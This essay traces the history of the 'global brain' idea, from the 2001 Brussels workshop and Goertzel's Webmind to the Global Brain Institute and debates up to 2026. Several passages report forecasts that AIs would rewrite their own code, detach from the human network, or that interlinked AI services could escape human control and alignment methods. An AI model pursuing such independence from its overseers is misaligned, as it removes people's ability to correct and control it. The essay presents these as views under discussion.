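Heylighen gave two talks. One was about the technology of an intelligent Web, which he thought was still at the stage of reflexes because it passed signals along fixed links but did not yet learn from them. The other was "Why the Global Superorganism Must Evolve a Brain". In his abstract for the Global Brain Group, he argued that people and firms specialise and trade with each other because it makes them more productive. As they do so, goods, money and information move faster and with less friction. This generally makes people richer, healthier and freer, but Heylighen saw three dangers in it. People face more messages and choices than they can attend to, a disturbance in one place spreads to many others, and a small change can feed on itself until it becomes a catastrophe, such as a financial collapse or an epidemic.

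He concluded that society needed something like a central nervous system, which would filter information, follow the effects of events around the world and help people agree on common values. He thought most of it was already emerging from below as communication improved, but that the hardest problems also needed agreements from above, such as the Kyoto protocol on climate change and the World Trade Organization. This view is more political than the one in the FAQ, where he relied mainly on markets and the Web's technical standards.

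The dangers are real, but "must" in the title is too strong. Heylighen showed that society would benefit from a brain, but that benefit would not cause one to develop. Many species that would have benefited from a better brain died out without evolving one.

Bruce Edmonds, who had set up the archive of the group's early discussion, made a biological version of the objection. He argued that brains evolved because animals compete. They reproduce, their offspring vary, and those with more useful brains leave more descendants. There is only one Internet, with no rivals or offspring, so he thought evolution could not give it a brain, however cleverly its parts interacted. In his abstract, he told engineers who tried to make the whole network intelligent by design that "what you will get is a computer". He thought parts of the Internet might develop brains if they became separate units that could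 copy themselves reliably, and if people's need for information determined which of them survived.

Edmonds also considered what it would be like to live in such a system. Individuals who evolve separately within a community can improve their own position even if the community does slightly worse, whereas selection acting on the whole sacrifices individuals, at least somewhat, to the success of the whole. Garrido had feared something similar in 1996, but Edmonds gave a reason for it.

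Edmonds's argument works well against a brain that simply appears because society needs one, but it is much weaker against a designed brain. He described how animals came to have brains, but that does not rule out other ways of producing one, just as the evolution of birds' wings did not rule out people building aeroplanes.

Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko presented a simulation of artificial agents that lived on a simulated Internet, solved tasks to earn food, and reproduced. The agents could learn with neural networks, communicate in three ways and exchange information with friends, but they used none of these abilities. When food was plentiful, they spent 80% of their time mating and 20% working. The agents had evolved the simplest behaviour that was good enough, which did not involve intelligence. This suggests that competition is not enough either, and that the separate,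 competing units Edmonds wanted might stay stupid unless somebody gave them problems that rewarded intelligence.

George Pór (2001), in *Designing for the Emergence of a Global-scale Collective Intelligence*, argued that design and emergence are compatible, because people can design conditions that make a result likely even though they cannot design the result itself. He also thought that the group paid too much attention to individuals as the neurons of the global brain and too little to communities that learn together. Wikipedia, then six months old, would become a good example of what he meant, since its founders designed the rules and the software, and strangers wrote the encyclopedia. In the 2011 interview, Heylighen admitted that he had failed to foresee Wikipedia and named it among the technologies doing most to bring about the global brain.

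### Webmind, a cortex for the network

Goertzel had tried harder than anyone else at the workshop to engineer a global brain. In 1997 he and some friends had founded Webmind Inc. in New York to build a thinking machine and sell it. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalled that raising money was easy during the Internet boom. One of his backers told other investors that if the company failed, they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". At its peak the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. Then the boom ended, and the company closed on 2 April 2001, three months before the workshop. Shortly before he was due in Brussels, Goertzel (2001), in *Cognitive Bioscience*, asked the members of another mailing list to invest in a new firm that would use the same technology to analyse genes and proteins.

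The machine was called the Webmind AI Engine. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment" and complained that most AI researchers built programs for one narrow task. His program would have separate modules for reasoning, language, learning and other abilities, all working on a shared store of knowledge so that each could use what the others had found. Some kinds of learning needed far more computing power than the company could afford. A lighter program, Webworld, would spread that work over thousands or even millions of ordinary computers on the Internet.

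Groups of these engines would then become the "cortex" of the network. They would advise commercial websites, pass problems to people's home computers and communicate with each other in their own language. As in his essay of about 1996, Goertzel expected a Web mind first and a merger with people later, but he now added that the Web mind would take no more than ten years. Meanwhile the engine would study programming until it could rewrite its own code, and within a few years of doing so it would far exceed human intelligence.

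The timetable was unrealistic. When Webmind announced its likely bankruptcy, it still gave mid-2002 as the date for finishing the engine. Goertzel now said he needed money and another 18 to 24 months. In 2011, when his ten years were up, he expected human-level AI within the next few decades. But missing the dates doesn't show that the design was wrong, and his general idea, that an artificial mind could use the whole Internet as its library and workplace, did not depend on the company's success.

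His colleague Stephan Bugaj predicted a different order of events. In the abstract he sent to the Global Brain Group, he wrote that the next step would be "augmented humans", people with better interfaces, faster networks and a huge external memory. He thought people would find it easier to train AI systems as people and machines came to share more of the same world. He expected people and machines to keep cooperating long after that, because machines would remain worse than people at some things.

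Goertzel and Heylighen were still arguing about this in H+ Magazine. Heylighen valued the knowledge that people had already recorded above any one machine, and concluded that an intelligent system had to stay rooted in the global brain. Goertzel agreed that the first such minds would depend on human knowledge. But he thought they would use it as a person uses a library, to form their own ideas, and that some of them would eventually leave the human part of the network behind. Goertzel had the stronger argument on this point, because Heylighen's explanation of why a machine would need people's knowledge at first didn't show that it would still need people later.

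### Hibbard's arithmetic

Bill Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, also expected machines to dominate the network, but he got there by counting connections. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin. He was interested in a network's diameter, by which he meant the average number of steps in the shortest chain between two of its nodes. If everyone knows k people, then one step reaches k people, two steps reach at most k × k, and so on. In a network of N people the average distance is therefore at least about

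log N / log k.

Hibbard cited a book on the biology of the mind for the estimate that a person can know only about 200 others well. With 200 contacts each, four steps reach at most 1.6 billion people. The world had about 6 billion in 2001, so the formula gives a distance of about 4.2. The real figure is probably higher, because friends tend to know the same people. Hibbard put the distance between neurons at about 2.6 in the brains of mammals, from mice to whales. It stays about the same in larger brains because each neuron has more connections. He argued that this short distance matters for learning, because the signal that something went well or badly has to reach a neuron while the stimulus is still present.

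For humanity to reach an average of 2.6 steps between people, everybody would need nearly 5,800 close contacts, which is impossible. A machine has no such limit. If one machine were in contact with everyone, any two people would be only two steps apart through it. Hibbard concluded that machines, not people, must eventually become the largest nodes of the global brain.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not justify the "must". If each person has 200 contacts, the population would have to grow 200-fold to add one step to the distance. Growth from 6 to 10 billion would raise it only from 4.2 to 4.3. So the argument depends on the figure of 2.6, and Hibbard did not show that a society has to match a whale's brain. He saw part of the difficulty: people can remember what they did and connect it with a much later result, which neurons cannot do. He replied that human memory is finite, so a network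 that grew for ever would outgrow it, which is true, but humanity will not grow for ever.

Another part of the paper supports his conclusion much better. There he pointed out that search engines such as Google were already enormous nodes, with links to a large share of the Web. Companies had built them because they were useful, regardless of the ideal diameter of a brain. He also expected intelligent machines to tend towards monopoly, because each would become more valuable to its users as more people used it, and most people would want a close relationship with only one.

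Hibbard then argued that anything that learns needs values, meaning that it must count some results as good and others as bad. Evolution gave people values that mostly favour themselves and their relatives, but designers would choose the values of these machines. As the largest nodes in the global brain, the machines would influence its overall values more than people would. Hibbard wanted designers to give them the goal of human happiness and no interests of their own. He expected companies and governments to be tempted to build selfish machines instead, which he called very dangerous. He thought the public had to resist this, and suggested that educating the public was a natural task for the Global Brain Group.

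Others at the workshop had similar worries. Parker Rossman, a retired specialist in higher education, asked whether linked supercomputers would make human minds obsolete, and Vladimir Mokiy, from Moscow, warned that the global brain had no "Global Ethics". Hibbard went further than either. Less than a year earlier, the FAQ had contained a promise that humans would always remain in control, but he assumed they would not and proposed building the safeguard into the machines.

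That was a more honest starting point, but his paper does not answer the hardest questions, which are how a designer would define happiness and what the machine should do when a person's happiness and freedom conflict. Public education is also a weak defence against the monopoly he predicted. People who depend on a single machine for their friendships and information may understand that it serves its owner and still keep using it.

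## From discussion group to institute, 2002 to 2026

The Brussels workshop ended with much enthusiasm and many plans. According to Principia Cybernetica's *PCP-news digest* (2000), which runs into the autumn of 2001, volunteers were editing videos of the whole meeting, and one of them, Margeret Heath, was transcribing the discussions to map the ideas in them. The editors admitted that there was "still quite some work to do" to bring the different approaches together.

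The biggest plan was the conference in Silicon Valley. It was first proposed in late 2000, with Goertzel to chair it near San Francisco at the end of 2001. A few months later the organisers had moved it to 2002, probably at San Jose State University, and were inviting Bill Gates and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. The conference seems never to have taken place. Looking back in 2011, Heylighen and Goertzel mentioned the Brussels workshop but no later meeting. In 2015 the Global Brain Institute, the group's successor, announced "the first international conference on the Global Brain", though it may have meant only its own first.

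The workshop's special issue was probably never published. The organisers had promised it to *Foundations of Science*, but Heylighen named *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* instead in a draft of his contribution, which has references up to 2002. That journal did publish an issue on the global brain in January 2017, but it came from a different conference. Heylighen's contribution, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, appeared in a 2011 book on evolution, and a companion paper that he had expected to publish in 2002 came out in 2007.

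In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) complained that the failure of the old ideologies had left people with only gloom or relativism, and he offered the global brain as something to hope for.

### Organisms, encyclopedias and higher minds

*Conceptions of a Global Brain* is the group's most careful account of where its idea came from. In it, Heylighen sorted the earlier writers into three traditions and found something missing in each.

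Organicism treats society as a living body. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, noticed that the parts of a society depend on each other more as it grows, like the parts of an animal. But he also saw that an animal's consciousness sits in a small part of its body, while a society's is spread among all its members. Heylighen thought Spencer had missed the social brain because he had no idea of a global information network. Heylighen also accepted that organicism tends to defend the existing order. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, is supposed to have calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rose against the other organs, the whole body would die.

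Encyclopedism aims to collect all knowledge and make it available to everyone. Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science, imagined in 1935 that people would sit in their armchairs and read any passage they wanted on a personal screen. H. G. Wells wanted a permanent world encyclopedia, which he called a world brain and expected would bring peace. Heylighen objected that these writers relied too much on planning. Tim Berners-Lee, who created the Web, later ran into a similar problem with his semantic web, a scheme for labelling information in formal categories so that a computer could answer questions such as which birds cannot fly. People could not agree on the categories. Wikipedia got much further with looser rules, and had over three million articles in English by 2010.

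Emergentism is the most mystical of the traditions, and its proponents expect a higher consciousness. Its best-known author is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, who thought that a network of human thought, the noosphere, was enclosing the Earth and would unite people spiritually. Russell and Mayer-Kress also belong to this tradition. Heylighen suspected them all of wishful thinking, because they assumed that a global brain would appear once people communicated enough or became conscious enough.

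None of these traditions explains why selfish people would cooperate. A free rider, someone who takes the benefits of a group's work without contributing, does better than the others and so tends to multiply. Heylighen addressed this problem with evolutionary cybernetics, which combines natural selection with the study of control. He and Donald Campbell had argued that people who live closely together imitate the majority, so a lone free rider comes under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose shared rules favour cooperation then outcompete other groups, and better communication lets cooperation spread further. The Australian evolutionist John Stewart argued similarly about rulers. A warlord may seize a community to exploit it, but rival warlords will push him aside unless the community thrives, so he suppresses theft and violence.

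Both arguments work only while there are rivals. A cooperative group wins by beating less cooperative ones, and the warlord governs well because somebody might replace him. A group that included all of humanity would have no competitors, and neither would its ruler. Edmonds had made much the same objection at the workshop when he pointed out that there is only one Internet. Conformity is also hard to reconcile with Heylighen's statement in the FAQ that a global brain would be intelligent only if its members differed. In his account the majority imposes its beliefs and ideas along with its morals, so he could not easily reply that people can conform about honesty and still disagree about physics.

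He was more convincing about the Web. Information, unlike food, does not run out when people share it, so readers who contribute nothing do little harm. The published review also relies on stigmergy, which the draft had not mentioned. In this process, one person's work leaves a trace that prompts the next person to act. For example, someone writes a poor Wikipedia article, and a reader sees the mistakes and corrects them without being told to. Stigmergy explains a great deal about Wikipedia, but less about how a network would deal with people who leave false traces on purpose, since others may build on those just as readily.

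### The Global Brain Institute

The group became an institute because the Internet investor Yuri Milner liked the idea and funded it. Heylighen thanked him for sponsoring a Global Brain Institute, due to open soon, in *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, the notice for a seminar Heylighen gave in November 2011. web3.lu (2013) dates the institute's founding to January 2012 and gives its purpose as developing a mathematical theory of how information spreads across the Internet in a brainlike way. The institute belonged to the Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA) at the Free University of Brussels, and CLEA described the donation as "substantial". By July 2014 the mailing list, GBRAIN-L, had also passed to the institute, which the list's subscription form on Principia Cybernetica Web described as "formerly the Global Brain Group".

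The institute's main theoretical idea was challenge propagation. A challenge is any problem, question or opportunity that somebody could benefit from addressing. In the 2015 abstract *The Global Brain*, Heylighen described a model that represents people and devices as agents joined by weighted links. Challenges travel along these links, and a link becomes stronger when the agents that receive challenges through it benefit from them.

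Suppose a medical question is worth 10 points to whoever can answer it completely. A doctor extracts 4 points and passes the rest to a statistician, who extracts another 5. Together they have gained 9, which neither could have done alone. The link from the doctor to the statistician then gains weight, so the next similar question is more likely to take the same route.

This is Hebb's rule again, as in Bollen and Heylighen's experiment with nouns, but with benefit in place of clicks. This is an improvement because a click on a useless page no longer counts, but the programmer now has to decide what counts as a benefit. Heylighen described the general problem in a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, which organism.earth published as Heylighen and Wilson (2021), *Glimpsing the Global Brain*. He said that people who simulate agents often adjust the rules until the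 result looks nice, and then announce that they have proven something. They have shown only what those agents do under those rules. The same objection applies to his own institute's simulations until somebody compares them with the behaviour of real people on the Internet.

The Vienna conference took place in June 2015 as one track of a larger summit. The Global Brain Institute announced Heylighen and Dirk Helbing, of ETH Zürich, as keynote speakers, and its *Call for papers* listed Joslyn and Bollen as members of the scientific committee. The talks dealt less with algorithms than those in Brussels had, at least on the second day. The institute's *Conference Track Programme* (2015) lists talks that day on big data in the global South, politics and self-actualisation.

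The special issue followed in 2017. In its introduction, *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017) rejected what they called dystopian misconceptions and put their hopes in an "offer network", which would match what some people can offer with what others need. Goertzel was still interested enough to co-write a paper for the issue, *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance* (Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2017), which connected offer networks with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

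In *Creatures of the semiosphere*, a paper in the issue, the institute's co-director Marta Lenartowicz (2017) questioned the group's reason for expecting people to benefit. The group argued that because people were here first, they can select the technologies that serve them and drop the others. Lenartowicz doubted that individual people do the selecting. She argued that social systems, which grow out of human communication, may already be the most advanced intelligence on Earth and can become agents in their own right. If so, they will also influence which technologies survive, and what suits them may not suit people.

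One can accept this argument without believing that a company thinks. A company may adopt a machine because it raises profits, even if most of the people involved would rather do without it. Hibbard worried in 2001 that companies would build selfish machines. If Lenartowicz is right, they might do so without anyone in particular wanting it.

Michael Peters, an educational philosopher outside the institute, asked who owned the network in *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019). He wrote that undersea cables carry about 99% of Internet traffic, and cited an estimate that the number of cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had grown eightfold in five years. He called the institute's theory attractive but incomplete. Content can be free even when the cables carrying it are privately owned, and he thought that whoever owned the cables would govern the Internet. This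 is awkward for the theory, which defines the global brain as something no organisation controls, because thinking can be distributed across a network even if its ownership is concentrated.

By 2026 the institute had become hard to find. CLEA merged with a centre for logic and philosophy of science in 2024, with Heylighen as research director, and its home page in November 2026 advertised a busy programme of seminars but didn't mention the institute. The World Economic Forum's profile of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel still lists the institute, and in 2024 it was still among the affiliations of Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels. The mailing list was active in 2011, and its subscription form is still online, though that is weak evidence that people still use the list. Heylighen describes the Principia Cybernetica Project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

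Discussion of the global brain continues in Brussels, but it has moved away from the idea of a brain that organises itself. In October 2026 Vidal gave a seminar at CLEA on a "planetary cooperation barrier", a deadlock that keeps the world from acting as one system. He treated planetary governance as a design problem whose solution would need limits on sovereignty, different incentives and enforceable rules.

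### The founders' argument of 2011

Heylighen and Goertzel had their fullest argument in H+ Magazine, before the institute opened. They were friendly and agreed about a lot, but some differences remained.

Heylighen thought the global brain would give people as much or as little freedom as they wanted. His example was Google, which ranks its results so that users who can't be bothered to choose can take the first one, while others can scroll down as far as they like. Goertzel replied that people are never conscious of most of what influences them. Those influences now come from a fairly chaotic environment, he argued, but a mature global brain might be organised and have aims of its own, so people could become less free while feeling just as free as before.

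Heylighen answered that the present environment is much less chaotic than it looks. He said people take their language, table manners and almost all of their beliefs from others without thinking about it. He argued that a global brain could at least record the information behind its advice, so that people could inspect the reasons and reject them. He said he had questioned everything since he was 14, including whether 1 + 1 = 2, and had little fear of becoming a slave.

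Goertzel made the best point in the exchange in his reply. He argued that he and Heylighen had grown up before the network mattered much, and that a society that lived inside it might produce fewer people like them. The global brain would then offer freedom to the few who wanted it while encouraging nearly everyone else not to want it. He was not sure of this, since the Internet had also helped eccentrics find each other. Heylighen did not address this point. It undermines his position, because "as much as you want" is reassuring only if the system does not change what people want.

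They disagreed less about commercial secrecy. Goertzel observed that Google would not explain its rankings, because an explanation would give away its formulas. Heylighen called secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain, because users could not tell whether a company had taken money to put a product at the top, and outsiders could not improve the algorithms. He suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much better, but had no way to show it. His objection to secrecy was a large concession, since his answer about freedom had depended on people being able to inspect the reasons. He offered Wikipedia as the open alternative. Goertzel thought Wikipedia had many problems too, and was more interested in letting ordinary people watch the companies and governments that watch them.

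The argument about growth was partly about the shape of a curve. Heylighen did not expect progress to accelerate without limit. He expected an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, then steadily, and then levels off. The usual formula is

growth = r × x × (1 − x/K),

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. When x is 1% of K, the last factor is 0.99 and the growth is practically exponential. It is fastest when x reaches half of K, and falls to zero at K. Anyone living through the early part of the curve will therefore find it very hard to tell where the ceiling is. Heylighen thought that society might already have reached the steady middle part, because since about 2000 people had seemed too overwhelmed by change to innovate any faster. He admitted that this was a "decidedly subjective" impression.

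Goertzel agreed that people can absorb only so much change, but he didn't think this would limit machines. He expected AIs to come to dominate the global brain, which would serve as their "incubator", and then to split into two groups. Some would stay connected with people and advance at a moderate pace, while others would detach themselves and develop in ways that people could not follow. He saw no clear reason why their departure should destroy humanity.

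Heylighen based his objection on the theory that real intelligence develops only through constant interaction with a complicated world. He argued that a system can solve more problems if it can sense and do more, and that the best way to extend these abilities was to connect it with billions of people and their smartphones. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, for example, would be of little practical use without its enormous store of human knowledge. Goertzel replied that Watson mostly looked things up, unlike the minds he wanted to build.

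### The two forecasts in 2026

Heylighen was right about where machines would get their knowledge. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it from the Web. They also do part of what he had hoped the semantic web would do. In 2011 he conceded that machine inference on the Web had not yet had much impact, and Goertzel suggested that it might if an AI could label the pages itself. Language models can use ordinary text without those labels.

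That doesn't settle whether machines will keep needing people. AI agents that learned from people can now carry out long tasks without them, and Heylighen's theory does not easily account for this.

But people still choose the tasks, so this is well short of the independent minds Goertzel described. His prediction that some AIs would leave the human network has not come true, though he gave no date.

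The arrival of such agents does not refute Heylighen's S-curve either. In 2011 he still expected spectacular innovations, and denied only that their pace would keep increasing.

His advice to root an intelligent system firmly in the network was meant to make the machine more useful and keep it in touch with the world, but the same connection means a reckless machine can do more damage.

Goertzel's worry about freedom has held up better than Heylighen's reassurance. A language model usually responds to a question with one composed answer instead of a ranked list, and it often cannot show which of its training texts led to that answer. Both men disliked the secrecy of Google's rankings, and companies now also keep secret much of how they train their best models.

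Heylighen still writes that humanity is going through a metasystem transition towards a global brain. Others have taken up the idea and given AI a more central role. Robert Wright, whose earlier work on cooperation Heylighen had used in his historical review, returned to Teilhard's noosphere in *The God Test*. In a passage quoted in Undark's review (2026), he foresees a global brain whose neurons "increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs". This is compatible with Heylighen's definition, which includes both people and computers but sets no minimum for the people's share of the thinking.

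The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. She argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain, and that separate commercial AI services might organise themselves into larger systems that nobody designed or understands. The usual alignment methods, which try to make an AI do what people intend, might not work on such a system. In 2011 Heylighen trusted the network, while Goertzel was wary of a mind that might break away from it. If Schneider is right, a network could escape human control without any single machine in it trying to.
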